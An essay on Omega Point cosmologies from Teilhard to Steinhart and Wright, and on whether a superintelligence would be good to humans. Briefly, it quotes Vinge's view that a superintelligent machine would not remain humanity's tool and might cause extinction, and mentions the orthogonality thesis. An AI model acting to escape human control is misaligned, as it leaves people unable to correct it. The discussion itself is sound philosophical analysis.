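# Omega Point cosmologies and the belief that superintelligence will be good

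## The idea that cosmic evolution leads to good minds

*Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism* (Steinhart, 2008) defines an Omega Point theory as the view that the universe is evolving toward a godlike final state. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, coined the name for the end point of his system, which *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin* (Birx, 2015) describes as an attempt to join a personal God to cosmic evolution. The physicist Frank Tipler later used the name for a theory about the last moments of a collapsing universe. Steinhart traces the idea from Teilhard through Tipler and his co-author John Barrow to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and he thinks that many people who now use it do not know where it came from.

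Theories of this family bear on a question that is easy to state: why would anyone expect a mind far smarter than ours to be good? One might have local reasons, such as trust in the people who build it. The cosmic answer is more ambitious, and it rests on four premises:

1. Cosmic history moves toward more mind.
2. The movement will continue to superintelligence, that is, to a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual task.
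3. More mind brings more goodness.
4. That goodness will extend to us.

Hardly anyone in this tradition sets out the argument in this form, and several writers accept only part of it. Separating the premises is still useful, because each can fail while the others hold. Suppose a woman lives in a town whose hospital seems to have improved for a century. She reasons that its surgeons have been growing more skilled, that the hospital will eventually employ a genius, that more skilled surgeons are kinder, and that this one will therefore take good care of her. The records may show no improvement, only good decades and bad ones, and yet a kind genius may happen to arrive next spring and treat her. The improvement may be real, but the money may run out before a genius comes. The genius may come but be cold, though what little goodwill he has goes to his neighbours. Or he may be as kind as she hoped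 and, for that reason, spend his days treating sicker people in a poorer town and never see her.

Strictly speaking, anyone who denies that cosmic history moves toward mind must also deny that this movement will continue. But the conclusion depends only on superintelligence arriving, which could happen without a long trend toward mind.

The premises also need different kinds of evidence. Fossils and the history of the stars can help show whether mind has grown, but they have no obvious bearing on whether minds become kinder as they grow. A writer who infers kindness from growth therefore needs a further argument.

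### Goals, laws and trends

Teleology is the explanation of a process by the goal it moves toward. When someone claims that the universe is moving toward mind, it matters where that goal is supposed to come from.

The goal of cosmic evolution may come from God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) gives Plato's *Timaeus* as the ancient model, in which a divine craftsman makes the world and all things aim at an eternal good outside themselves. A goal set by God is the easiest kind to defend as good. A goal chosen by a good God would be good, and a God who loves people will presumably not leave them out of it. But this argument depends on God's existence and character, which no study of evolution will settle.

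The goal may instead belong to nature's own laws. Aristotle placed a living thing's goal inside it, as a principle of change that guides its development without a craftsman. Such goals explain why an embryo develops as it does, but they are not a plan for the history of the universe. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, an atheist, proposed something closer to a plan in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), where he suggested that nature might have teleological laws in addition to the ordinary physical ones. In *Explaining Value*, Lott (2014) reads him as making value itself the end that explains why living things emerged and evolved. A scathing review of *Mind and Cosmos* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the only evidence for such laws is that they would make creatures like us more likely. An improbable outcome also doesn't require a special law. Reason was very unlikely on a young, hot planet,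 but became much less so once there were social animals with complex nervous systems. Even if teleological laws existed, they might not favour good minds, because a law under which matter tends to organise itself into minds could hold in a universe full of cruel ones. Nagel avoids this difficulty only because he puts value into the law from the start.

The remaining possibility is that there is no goal, only a trend that somebody interprets as one. Kant thought that nature appears to have purposes because our faculties are limited. The philosopher of science Karl Popper made a related point about history, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains by comparing the logical form of statements about laws and trends. A scientific law is a universal statement that a result will follow whenever certain conditions hold, while a statement about a trend covers only what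 has been happening in a particular place over a particular time. A trend may stop or reverse when the conditions it depends on change, as the hospital's did when the money ran out. We therefore need to explain a trend before we can base a prediction on it.

Herbert Spencer argued in *Social Statics* (1851) that progress is "not an accident, but a necessity". He admitted that inferring future progress from past progress was only "a plausible speculation", but he believed a universal law lay beneath it. He held that all evil comes from a poor fit between a creature's constitution and its conditions. Faculties grow with use and shrink without it, so he reasoned that every misfit is always diminishing and must eventually disappear. He thought human beings still carried the habits of a predatory past, in which each had to sacrifice the welfare of others to his own, and that life in society would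 wear these habits away. He considered the coming of the ideal man as certain as the fact that all men will die.

Spencer's argument is much weaker than its tone suggests. A quantity can shrink for ever without reaching zero, and conditions can change faster than creatures adapt to them. Spencer also relied on the inheritance of acquired characteristics, which biologists have since rejected as the main mechanism of evolution. And he said his conclusion held only if the human race continued and "the constitution of things" remained the same. Popper would have asked for that concession, since the question was whether the conditions would last. Spencer seems to have become less confident later. In *Social Statics, abridged and revised* (1892), he changed the chapter title "The Evanescence of Evil" to "The Evanescence [? Diminution] of Evil".

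Popper also argued that no society can scientifically predict what it will know in the future, because it would then already know it. Since history depends on the growth of knowledge, he concluded that nobody can predict the course of history either. If this is right, it counts against treating superintelligence as a certainty, but not against probabilistic forecasts or the conditional claim that such minds will appear if research continues as it has.

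### Good, and good to us

A mind can be good without being good to us. A surgeon who leaves his town for a poorer one may be doing what he ought to do, and a superintelligence that gave equal weight to every being that can suffer might find better uses for the Earth than keeping its present inhabitants comfortable. A mind can also be good to us without being good, just as a man who dotes on his dog is good to the dog however he treats everyone else. "Us" is ambiguous too. It may mean the people now alive, or it may include whatever their descendants become, and an outcome that is excellent for those descendants may include nobody we would recognise.

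Transhumanists were the first to argue about this idea in earnest. They advocate using technology to enhance human capacities, and they regard present-day humans as a stage on the way to posthuman forms. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, already expected the human species one day to be "consciously fulfilling its real destiny" (quoted in Metanexus' *Engaging Transhumanism*). The Extropians were a later and more combative branch. The philosopher Max More and a friend launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 with a print run of fifty copies, and the Extropians' mailing list, started in 1991, hosted much of the early debate on superintelligence. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) describes the movement as something close to libertarian transhumanism.

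Goertzel, an AI researcher, was disturbed by a 1993 exchange between the writer Mark Dery and Moravec, one of the movement's heroes. Dery asked about the social consequences of advanced robots. Moravec answered that these were largely irrelevant, because people were "going to be left behind like the second stage of a rocket", and that what matters in the long run is what is left over. On this view, the future can go well, perhaps magnificently, without having a place for us. Max More, by contrast, wrote that the superior being of the future would "exude benevolence". Goertzel could not reconcile the two attitudes, though he acknowledged that Moravec had been playing devil's advocate.

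### The Singularity

These hopes came to be organised around the word "singularity", whose use in this sense dates fairly exactly to March 1993. At a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center that month, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that technology would soon create minds of greater than human intelligence. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) gave that name to the point at which such minds begin to drive progress and our old models of the world stop working. This is unrelated to a singularity in physics, where quantities such as density become infinite, although Tipler's theory involves one of those.

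Vinge reasoned by analogy with evolution. Natural selection has to test changes in the world, over generations, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such experiments faster still would speed up progress again, including the design of even better minds, on an even shorter timescale. He listed several ways such a mind could arise: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

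Vinge quoted an earlier account of this runaway by the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines than people can, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". Good called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge did not believe it would be docile, and wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

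Vinge, who defined the Singularity, did not promise that it would be good. He thought it would come if it was possible, because the advantages of automation are so great that a ban would only let someone else get there first. He regarded human extinction as one possible result, and asked readers to consider the different ways people treat animals. At best, he hoped that humans would become their own successors and that those who chose to stay as they were would receive "benign treatment". Even then, he wondered what fellow-feeling a mind that grew without limit could still have for the person it began as. He allowed that a mind built from scratch might be gentler than ours, because it would lack our evolutionary history of deadly competition. This reason for hope is the opposite of the argument from cosmic evolution, since it depends on the new mind not being a product of the process that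 made us.

A singularitarian is someone who expects the Singularity and works to bring it about or to make it go well. The term applies whether or not the person thinks a good outcome requires work. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young Extropian, ran a mailing list of the same name. According to Goertzel, discussions there led to the founding of the Singularity Institute.

Singularitarians would later divide over moral realism and the orthogonality thesis. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. A realist can hope that a better reasoner will discover moral truths much as it discovers theorems, but to be good, the reasoner must also care about those truths. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If it is true, knowing that a mind is very intelligent gives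 us almost no evidence about whether it wants what is good.

### Older forms of the idea

Versions of the idea circulated well before Teilhard, but they promised different things. Spencer promised that everyone would become good, because a person adapted to society would want only what he could have without harming others. He meant perfected humans, though, not a higher kind of mind. Under the cosmic law he published in 1862, everything passes from the uniform to the complex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer* notes that he expected this process to end in equilibrium and dissolution, and that late in life he had much less faith in industrial societies avoiding war. The French philosopher Henri Bergson at first promised growing complexity but not goodness. Robert Kleinman, quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Creative Evolution*, describes Bergson's evolution as a vital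 impulse that produces ever more complex forms and improvises as it goes, which leaves no fixed destination. Bergson added a promise of goodness in 1932. According to the encyclopedia article *Bergson, Henri*, he held that a God of love communicates the impulse through mystics, and that it gives rise to a morality that embraces all humanity. The Russian cosmists were a loose group of thinkers who saw humanity's future in space. One of them, the Moscow librarian Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), did not promise a good outcome. He thought nature was blind and deadly, and that people had a duty to master it and to use science to raise their dead ancestors. The rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935) did promise goodness. He believed perfected beings would fill the cosmos and free it from suffering, partly by painlessly ending lower forms of life, so whether his future would be good for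 us depends on where he would have ranked us.

### Timeline

- **1938–1940:** Teilhard writes *The Phenomenon of Man*. The Church does not let him publish it, and it appears in 1955, after his death.
- **1965:** Good publishes his account of the intelligence explosion.
- **1986:** Barrow and Tipler publish *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*.
- **1988:** Moravec publishes *Mind Children*, and the first issue of *Extropy* comes out.
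- **1993:** Vinge defines the Singularity.
- **1994:** Tipler publishes *The Physics of Immortality*.
- **1998:** Astronomers report that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which is bad news for a theory that requires a collapse.
- **2000:** The journalist Robert Wright publishes *Nonzero*, on the direction of evolution and history. Yudkowsky and others found the Singularity Institute.
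- **2005:** Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*.
- **2012:** The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes the orthogonality thesis under that name.
- **2014:** Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brings the case for worry to a wide public.
- **2022 to the present:** Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online, again presents the growth of intelligence as a tendency of the physical universe that people should help along.

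## Teilhard de Chardin's ascent to the Omega Point

Teilhard accepted all four premises, and he thought he could go a long way toward establishing them without theology. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, Teilhard de Chardin (1955) asks people to read his book "purely and simply as a scientific treatise". He explains in the preface that he wants to find a law for the order in which things have appeared, and that he leaves deeper speculation to philosophers and theologians. The book moves from matter to life, thought and the future, and discusses Christianity in an epilogue. If the argument works as he intended, a reader with no religious beliefs should be able to follow it at least as far as Omega.

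### From atoms to reflection

Teilhard described the history of the universe as a growth in complexity. In a definition that Steinhart quotes, a thing is more complex the more parts it has, the tighter their organisation, and the more numerous and varied the links between them. A bacterium is much more complex than a sand dune, even though the dune may have more grains than the bacterium has molecules, because the grains have almost nothing to do with one another. Stars build heavier atoms out of hydrogen but can produce little that is more complex. Complexity increases further on planets, where large molecules, cells and eventually brains appear.

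According to Teilhard's law of complexity-consciousness, the richer and better organised a structure is, the more developed its consciousness. He used "consciousness" to mean mental activity of any kind, however faint. His evidence came from animals, which seem to have richer inner lives the more developed their brains are. This is a sensible rough generalisation about animals, but Teilhard meant the law to cover everything, including molecules, and nobody has observed consciousness in a molecule.

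Teilhard used another principle to attribute consciousness even to particles. As Medawar reconstructs the reasoning in a 1961 review, also called *The Phenomenon of Man*, Teilhard believed that whatever appears in evolution must already have existed in some obscure form. People are conscious, so there must be "some sort of psyche in every corpuscle", even if it is too faint to notice. People also love, so the affinity that joins atoms into molecules must contain a rudiment of love.

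The principle looks false, since water is wet though no single molecule of it is. A panpsychist, who thinks that all matter has some degree of mind, can answer that wetness is only a matter of how molecules behave together, whereas feeling does not seem to be a matter of behaviour, and nobody has explained how wholly unfeeling parts could add up to it. This is a respectable argument, but it would show only that atoms have faint minds, and it gives no reason to expect those minds to grow. The argument about love is weaker. Particles repel one another as well as attract, so if attraction is the rudiment of love, repulsion should be the rudiment of hatred. Hatred would then be just as old as love, and we would have as much reason to expect it to shape the future.

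Teilhard explained the growth by dividing energy into two kinds. Tangential energy is what physicists ordinarily mean by energy. Radial energy is psychic, belongs to the inner side of things and rises as matter becomes more complex. Steinhart takes it to be the force that drives matter to organise itself. Teilhard considered the origin of human thought as sharp a change as hot water boiling into steam. In his account, the "psychical temperature" of living things had been rising for more than 500 million years when a small further change in the brain of an ape, almost invisible from outside, turned consciousness back on itself. Teilhard called this reflection, and it means that a human being knows that he knows things, whereas an animal only knows them.

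### A thinking layer around the Earth

Teilhard thought that once reflective creatures exist, evolution stops spreading out and begins to draw together. In his introduction to the English translation, Julian Huxley contrasts about 8,500 species of birds and over half a million of insects with the single human species. Migration and intermarriage kept human groups from separating into species, and better communications have since been drawing their cultures together. The Earth's roundness helps, because people spreading over a sphere must eventually meet. In 1952 Teilhard compared humanity to a cyclotron, a machine in which particles circle in a confined space until they reach enormous energies.

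This process forms the noosphere, the layer of thought that humans and their technology make around the Earth. Teilhard coined the word in 1925. Huxley mildly complained that Teilhard never settled whether it meant the people who think or the body of ideas they live among. In his essay *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*, available on the Religion Online website, Teilhard says that the noosphere is both a zone of the planet and a sort of higher individual, with something like a super-consciousness of its own.

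Teilhard relied heavily on this convergence. In *Faith in Peace*, another essay on Religion Online, he acknowledges many reasons for scepticism but says that this one fact about our species cancels them all. It is hard to see how it could. Interbreeding explains why we are one species, and telephones explain how we keep in contact, but neither explains why we should get on. Both world wars depended on railways, telegraphs and a world economy, and Teilhard served as a stretcher-bearer in the first. One can reply on his behalf that such wars belong to an early stage, when circumstances have pushed people together but they have not yet learned to want it. But then something other than convergence has to make them want it.

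In Teilhard's view, machines belong to the noosphere as much as people do. In a passage from *The Future of Man* that Steinhart quotes, he says that radio and television already link everyone in a sort of "etherized" consciousness. He adds that "those astonishing electronic computers" spare our brains tedious work and also increase the speed of thought, which prepares a revolution in research. He saw all these devices together as the manifestation of "a kind of super-Brain". He also noticed that machines were helping to multiply machines, which made their growth self-reinforcing. Steinhart thinks Teilhard was almost certainly the first to discuss technological progress accelerating until human intelligence becomes superintelligence.

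Teilhard's super-Brain is humanity's own mind, with computers speeding up the thinking that people do, rather than an artificial intelligence in the usual sense. This makes the fourth premise easier for him to defend than for anyone who expects a machine with a mind separate from ours, since a superintelligence that consists of human beings has at least some reason to look after them. The reason is not conclusive, because people can also harm the cells they consist of. Teilhard also wanted people to use their intelligence to improve their brains. He expected them to gain control of heredity, and he called for "a nobly human form of eugenics", for individuals and then for society, though its effects would depend heavily on who decided what was noble.

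### Why Omega has to be someone

Teilhard's Omega Point is the final union of conscious beings in a personal, divine centre that draws evolution toward itself. He argued that this centre must be personal because evolution rises toward consciousness. It should therefore end in a supreme consciousness, which would contain whatever is most perfect in ours. He thought our consciousness is most perfect in that each of us is a person, someone who can say "I". A vast impersonal system would therefore be less perfect than the people inside it.

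This does not follow, because a process that goes up need not have a top. The whole numbers keep increasing, but there is no largest one. Teilhard also chooses which features of human consciousness to count as perfections. Human beings can love more deeply than lizards can, but they are also better at torture, and nothing in the fossil record shows that evolution is heading toward love and that torture is only a by-product. Huxley, who shared Teilhard's high opinion of personality, says that its pre-eminence was "a matter of faith" for Teilhard, though one Teilhard supported with reasons.

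Teilhard held that a personal Omega already exists, beyond evolution as well as at its end, and is not just something that humanity will one day become. To move people, gather them and hold them together, he says, the centre "must be conceived as pre-existing and transcendent". He thought that love moves people to unite from within, and that nobody can love an abstraction, or a person who will not exist for a million years. A centre that evolution had merely produced would also perish with the Earth. On Medawar's reading of the book, we should be able to detect Omega now, as a surplus of personal energy that does not come from us.

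Teilhard's reasoning is quite good of its kind, which makes it easy to miss what it leaves out. He works out what Omega would have to be like if something were going to unite humanity through love, but he doesn't show that anything will, just as showing that a bridge could stand only with a pier in midstream doesn't show that the pier exists.

Teilhard still had to explain how people could become one while remaining many. He answered that persons join centre to centre, without merging as drops of water do. The members of a string quartet can play as one only if each plays a different part, and two people who love each other do not become less distinct. He used the same idea to answer the charge of pantheism, the doctrine that God and the universe are identical. He wrote that in the final state God is "all in everyone" through love, rather than becoming everything. Medawar compared this solution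 to an adventure serial in which the hero escapes "with one bound".

Medawar is unfair here, because Teilhard's picture is coherent and answers the question of who "us" includes, which most writers in this tradition leave open. For Teilhard, it includes the dead, whose souls break away one by one and carry their consciousness up to Omega. But this requires a God who already exists and loves people, which nothing in the history of atoms and brains could provide.

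### Survival and refusal

None of this will happen if humanity dies out first. Teilhard lists ways it could, including cosmic collisions, microbes, sterility, war and revolution. He accepts that these are possible in theory but says we need not fear a premature end, because "we have higher reasons for being sure that they will not happen".

Teilhard claims to know this from past evolution. But in *The End of the Species*, on Religion Online, he writes that a few species survive as living fossils, that far more vanish, and that every living form will eventually die out. That record gives little reason to expect humans to survive. Our ancestors' survival is not evidence that we will, since any creature able to raise the question must have ancestors that survived.

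Teilhard's real argument was that evolution would be absurd if it failed now. In one of the aphorisms Medawar collected, he says that "the best guarantee that a thing should happen" is that it seems "vitally necessary" to us. But a man lost in a desert finds water vitally necessary and may still die of thirst. Steinhart notes a related argument that Teilhard never developed: spirit can grow without limit, and whatever is possible in this universe seems to get realised, so spirit will grow without limit. But Teilhard had granted that the catastrophes were possible too, so the same reasoning implies that they will also happen. His arguments rest on a rule he states in *The Position of Man in Nature and the Significance of Human Socialization*, also on Religion Online, that "the greater coherence is an infallible sign of the greater truth". A universe with a point may well make a more coherent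 story than one without, but accepting the story as true for that reason leaves little role for evidence.

People, unlike trilobites, can see disasters coming and prevent them. This may make our chances better than the average species', but it doesn't guarantee that we will survive. Convergence also adds a danger, because a single interconnected humanity has no separate branch to carry on if it fails. Steinhart counts Teilhard as an early believer in what Barrow and Tipler later called the Final Anthropic Principle, the claim that intelligent information-processing must arise in the universe and will then never die out. But even Steinhart, about as friendly a reader as Teilhard has had, says that Teilhard held his version of it as a matter of religious faith.

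Teilhard was less sure that everyone would join the ascent. According to *The task before us now*, a guide to his writings from the American Teilhard Association, *The Future of Man* describes a "grand option" that humanity must face, which implies that people can decline it. Near the end of *The Phenomenon of Man*, he considers two possible endings. He prefers the one in which hatred and war fade as the Earth nears its end. In the other, evil grows alongside good, and the noosphere splits between those who accept Omega and those who refuse it. The ascent still succeeds, but only for the part of humanity that consents. This qualifies the fourth premise considerably. It also fits poorly with the claim that more mind brings more goodness, since the people who refuse would be as highly evolved as those who accept.

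### Medawar's objections and Huxley's sympathy

*The Phenomenon of Man* was a best-seller in France, and the 1959 translation did very well in Britain. In *Teilhard de Chardin*, a sympathetic notice, Towers doubted that any previous book by a Roman Catholic priest had received such tributes from the English press. Medawar, a Nobel Prize-winning immunologist, thought that most of the book was nonsense and that Teilhard had taken great pains to deceive himself before he deceived others. People remember his review for its insults, but it also contains arguments.

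Medawar's most serious charge is that Teilhard cheats with words by taking "energy", "tension" and "force" from physics, using them as metaphors, and then reasoning as though they had kept their scientific meaning. Teilhard treats consciousness sometimes as a form of energy, sometimes as a dimension, and sometimes as something that has mass and comes in particles.

In *Teilhard's two energies* (2005), Morowitz, Schmitz-Moormann and Salmon tried to resolve the difficulty about energy by using Gibbs free energy, which determines the direction of a process at constant temperature and pressure. It is defined as G = H − TS, where H is enthalpy (roughly, heat content), T is temperature and S is entropy. Entropy depends on how many arrangements of the particles are possible, and information theorists measure missing information with a formula of the same form. Free energy therefore has one component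 that concerns heat and another that concerns arrangement, which Morowitz and his co-authors call calorimetric and noetic ("of the mind"). They conclude that Teilhard's intuition was valid.

They are right that physicists use a kind of energy, called free energy, that depends partly on order. But order need not be mental, and things do not always become more orderly when their free energy falls. Water in a freezer lowers its free energy by turning into ice, which is more orderly, but on a warm table the ice lowers it by melting.

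Medawar himself had suggested that "radial energy" might be a confused name for information. A fertilised human egg carries more elaborate genetic instructions than a bacterium does, and in that sense one can call it higher. He objected, however, to identifying information with consciousness. Teilhard's admirers can reply with his remark, quoted in Sherman's *An Ever Diverse Pair*, that an account of the universe is unsatisfying unless it covers the interior of things as well as the exterior. This is surely correct, since minds are part of the world. But Teilhard wrote as if he already had a science of consciousness, and his remark is only a reason to look for one.

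Medawar also denied that evolution has a main track. He observed that Teilhard finds nervous systems becoming more complex in every line of descent only by leaving out the exceptions. Teilhard discounts plants, and insects are a problem for his claim. Teilhard could make the weaker claim that the brainiest animals alive have tended to become brainier over time, which plants would not contradict. Biologists would have to judge whether that is true, but even if it is, it would not show that evolution happened for the sake of producing brainier animals.

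Medawar directed some of his review's harshest criticism at Huxley. He complained that Huxley's introduction mostly points out parallels between Teilhard's thinking and Huxley's own, and that Huxley praised the book while declining to follow its attempt to reconcile Christianity with evolution, which was its main subject. He also accused both Huxley and Teilhard of confusion about thermodynamics. Huxley had written that evolution runs counter to the second law, under which disorder tends to increase, but that it does so with the aid of the sun's energy. That qualification removes the conflict, because the law forbids a decrease in total entropy only in an isolated system, and the Earth takes in sunlight and gives off heat.

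Huxley had better reasons for his sympathy than Medawar allowed. He met Teilhard in Paris in 1946 and found that they had been working separately on the same idea, that human history continues biological evolution by other means. But they disagreed on several points. Huxley thought it safer to call complexity a precondition of mind than its cause. He could not tell whether Omega was supposed to be God, and he wondered whether it was really final or only the furthest state we can now imagine. Most importantly, Teilhard thought that love comes from Omega and will prevail, while Huxley thought that people must supply it themselves. He concluded that humanity can realise the possibilities of its future "on condition that we increase our knowledge and our love", but he did not promise that we will.

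So an unbeliever and a priest could both embrace the book, each accepting half of it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi found this suspicious. In a 1960 review, excerpted in Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023), he wrote that a text can't be wholly satisfying if people with opposite views can read it with equal enthusiasm.

### Steinhart's computational reading

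Steinhart proposes to rescue Teilhard's theory by replacing consciousness with computation. He thinks Teilhard was wrong to consider polymers, cells and sponges conscious. But cells do store and process information, and more complex organisms do more of it.

This also gives Steinhart an answer to another of Medawar's objections, that complexity can't be measured on a single scale. He borrows the physicist Charles Bennett's notion of logical depth, roughly the time a computer would need to produce an object from the shortest program for it. A crystal is shallow because a short program can quickly print its repeating pattern. A random string of digits is also shallow, because its shortest program just contains the string and copies it out. Living things should be deep, because their structure reflects a long history. On Bennett's account, deeper objects should appear later in any evolutionary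 process, which gives the first premise some respectable support. But an evolutionary process could still run for a long time without producing deep objects.

Steinhart's measure of mind is less successful. He says one computer is more powerful than another if it can simulate the other but the other cannot simulate it. Any general-purpose computer with enough memory can simulate any other, so the scale levels off at about the level of a laptop. A planet-sized mind would be faster and have more memory, but it would rank no higher. Steinhart avoids this problem by supposing that an infinite network of infinitely powerful computers lies beneath the material world. He identifies this network with the pleroma, Teilhard's term for the medium in which persons reach their perfection. The physicists he cites suggest that the universe may be fundamentally computational, but Steinhart acknowledges that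 he is going beyond the finite machines of that theory.

The network does provide a model of union without loss of individuality. The philosopher Josiah Royce imagined a perfect map of England drawn on the soil of England. A perfect map must show itself, so it contains a smaller copy, which contains a still smaller one, and so on without end. Two such maps in different counties would each contain the other and would still be two maps. Steinhart argues that if persons were programs running on infinite machines, each could contain an exact image of all the others and remain distinct. This is an ingenious defence of an idea that Medawar thought indefensible. But someone could carry a perfect model of everybody else without loving them, and would be well placed to manipulate them.

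Steinhart therefore needs another reason to expect goodness. He argues that some civilisation will probably reach a cosmic level, that it will be able to simulate all lesser civilisations, and that ethics and its own desire for omniscience will oblige it to do so. He adds that it will be sensitive to its obligations, and so will restore us to life and guide us upward. The cosmic argument was meant to establish that so powerful a civilisation would care about its obligations, but Steinhart assumes this without arguing for it. Teilhard at least had a reason to believe it, because his Omega was God. Steinhart acknowledges that no Omega Point theory is easy to defend, and that we can argue at most for some probability of getting so far.

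### The Church and the unfinished human being

Teilhard's religious superiors distrusted his ideas long before scientists did. In the 1920s they stopped him from teaching in Paris because of what he had said about original sin and evolution, and in 1950 Rome refused him permission to publish a reworked version of his main book. In 1962, seven years after his death, the Holy Office, then the Vatican's department for doctrine, issued a formal warning about his works. It declined to judge his science but found ambiguities and "even serious errors" that offended Catholic doctrine. It urged bishops and the heads of seminaries and universities to protect their students from the books, but did not place them on the Index, the Church's list of forbidden works.

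The warning did not spell out the errors, but the trouble over original sin suggests an objection that matters well beyond Catholicism. On the traditional view, a creature can know perfectly well what is good and still refuse it, as Lucifer did. If so, greater intelligence does not bring greater goodness, and a world of higher minds may only be a world of more capable sinners. Teilhard tended to see evil as a by-product of evolution's unfinished work, and his appendix on it takes up about four pages of the 1959 English edition of *The Phenomenon of Man*. The best reply is that his second ending does leave room for refusal, and that later churchmen have been kinder to him. In 2009 Pope Benedict XVI praised his "great vision" of the cosmos as an act of worship. But one can admire the vision and still think that it makes too little of sin.

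The argument now extends to artificial intelligence. Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. The full title of the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". Two weeks after its release, the theologian and Franciscan sister Ilia Delio (2026) objected in *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'* that safeguarding the person was not enough. She reads the encyclical as answering "remain" to the question of what it means to be human in the age of AI, and finds that answer too small for both the tradition Leo invokes and the moment he is addressing.

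Teilhard naturally appeals to someone who holds that view. He agreed with Nietzsche that man is unfinished and must be surpassed, and if he was right, protecting human beings as they are means protecting an intermediate stage. But he would not have objected to safeguarding the person, since persons are what Omega preserves. He thought they could last only in a universe that was making them more personal. It is hard to know which changes do that. A computer may make a scientist more fully herself by speeding up her thinking, but perhaps not by doing the thinking for her, and it can be hard to tell from outside which it is doing. Teilhard could welcome such changes in advance because he was sure where they were leading. Anyone less sure has to judge each one separately, and may end up agreeing with Leo about some machines and with Delio about others.

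## Whether evolution moves toward complexity and cooperation

The journalist Robert Wright accepts the trend that Teilhard noticed but not his explanation of it. In Metanexus' *Nonzero*, a long summary of his own 2000 book, Wright credits Teilhard with seeing that societies, like living things, tend to become more complex, and with vaguely anticipating the internet. But he asks how seriously historians could take an Omega that lies "outside Time and Space". He thinks natural selection and human nature can account for the whole trend, and he argues this for twenty-two chapters before asking whether the trend has a purpose.

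Game theorists call an interaction zero-sum when one player can gain only what another loses, as in tennis. In a non-zero-sum interaction, the players can gain together or lose together. Wright's purest example is the crew of Apollo 13, who would either all get home or all die. Most interactions combine the two. If a van costs a dealer $15,000 and is worth $20,000 to a customer, a sale leaves them $5,000 better off in total, but they may still disagree about how to divide it.

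Wright thinks non-zero-sum interactions drive history. New technologies let more people gain by dealing with one another, and people build institutions to secure those gains, so societies become larger and more complex. He applies the same reasoning to genes. The genes in a body usually spread only if the body survives, so selection favours genes that work well together. Wright accepts that the strong often exploit the weak and that everyone can lose a non-zero-sum game, but he believes mutual gain prevails in the long run.

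Wright concludes that natural selection, given long enough, was almost certain to produce a species about as intelligent as ours. He also concludes that once culture had gathered momentum, in the later Stone Age, it was almost certain to lead to a society that spans the planet. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama wrote in *Evolution's Hidden Purpose* that Wright had done "an astonishingly effective job" of finding a direction in history.

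Wright's argument for purpose is more speculative. He imagines an alien visitor to whom a billion years is a week. If she kills everything that flies, flight evolves again, and if she kills the cleverest animals, other clever ones eventually replace them. Evolution seems to keep moving toward complexity whatever she does. It adjusts by processing information, since genes that suit their surroundings spread and others don't. Plants and guided missiles also pursue goals by processing information, but rivers do not. Wright says he knows of nothing else that behaves like this without having a purpose, and he counts the likeness as evidence, though not proof.

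The biosphere's likeness to a plant is weaker than it looks. We say that a plant grows toward the light in order to get light because its ancestors left more offspring when they reached it. As far as anyone knows, the Earth's biosphere had no ancestors and did not outcompete biospheres that were worse at producing clever animals. Markets are also a counterexample, because they use the information in prices to reroute grain after a flood, though nobody designed them to. The alien's experiment is imaginary, so Wright has to assume its result. He needs evidence that complexity tends to grow.

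### A random walk away from the wall

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould agreed that the most complex organisms have become more complex, but denied that this shows that evolution tends toward complexity. In *Full House* (1996) he compared evolution to a drunk staggering out of a bar, with a wall on one side and a gutter on the other. The drunk has no preference for the gutter, but ends up there because he can't walk through the wall. Life began about as simple as it could be, so it could only spread toward greater complexity.

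In a simple example, sixteen lineages start at complexity level 1, the lowest possible. In each round, half the lineages at each level move up one level and the other half move down one, except at level 1, where the other half stay.

| Round | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
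| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.19 |

The average level has more than doubled and one lineage has reached level 5, though nothing in the rules favours complexity. Level 1 is still the most common, which fits Gould's view that bacteria have always been the dominant form of life. If the sixteen lineages had started at level 10, far from the wall, they would have spread between levels 6 and 14 after four rounds, and their average would still be 10.

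Biologists call a trend of this kind passive. In a driven trend, descendants should usually be more complex than their ancestors, even far from the minimum. Daniel McShea looked for this pattern in the backbones of mammals in the 1990s and did not find it, though a driven trend might show up elsewhere. Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, concluded that evolution does have an "arrow of complexity" but that a passive trend is the most reasonable explanation for it.

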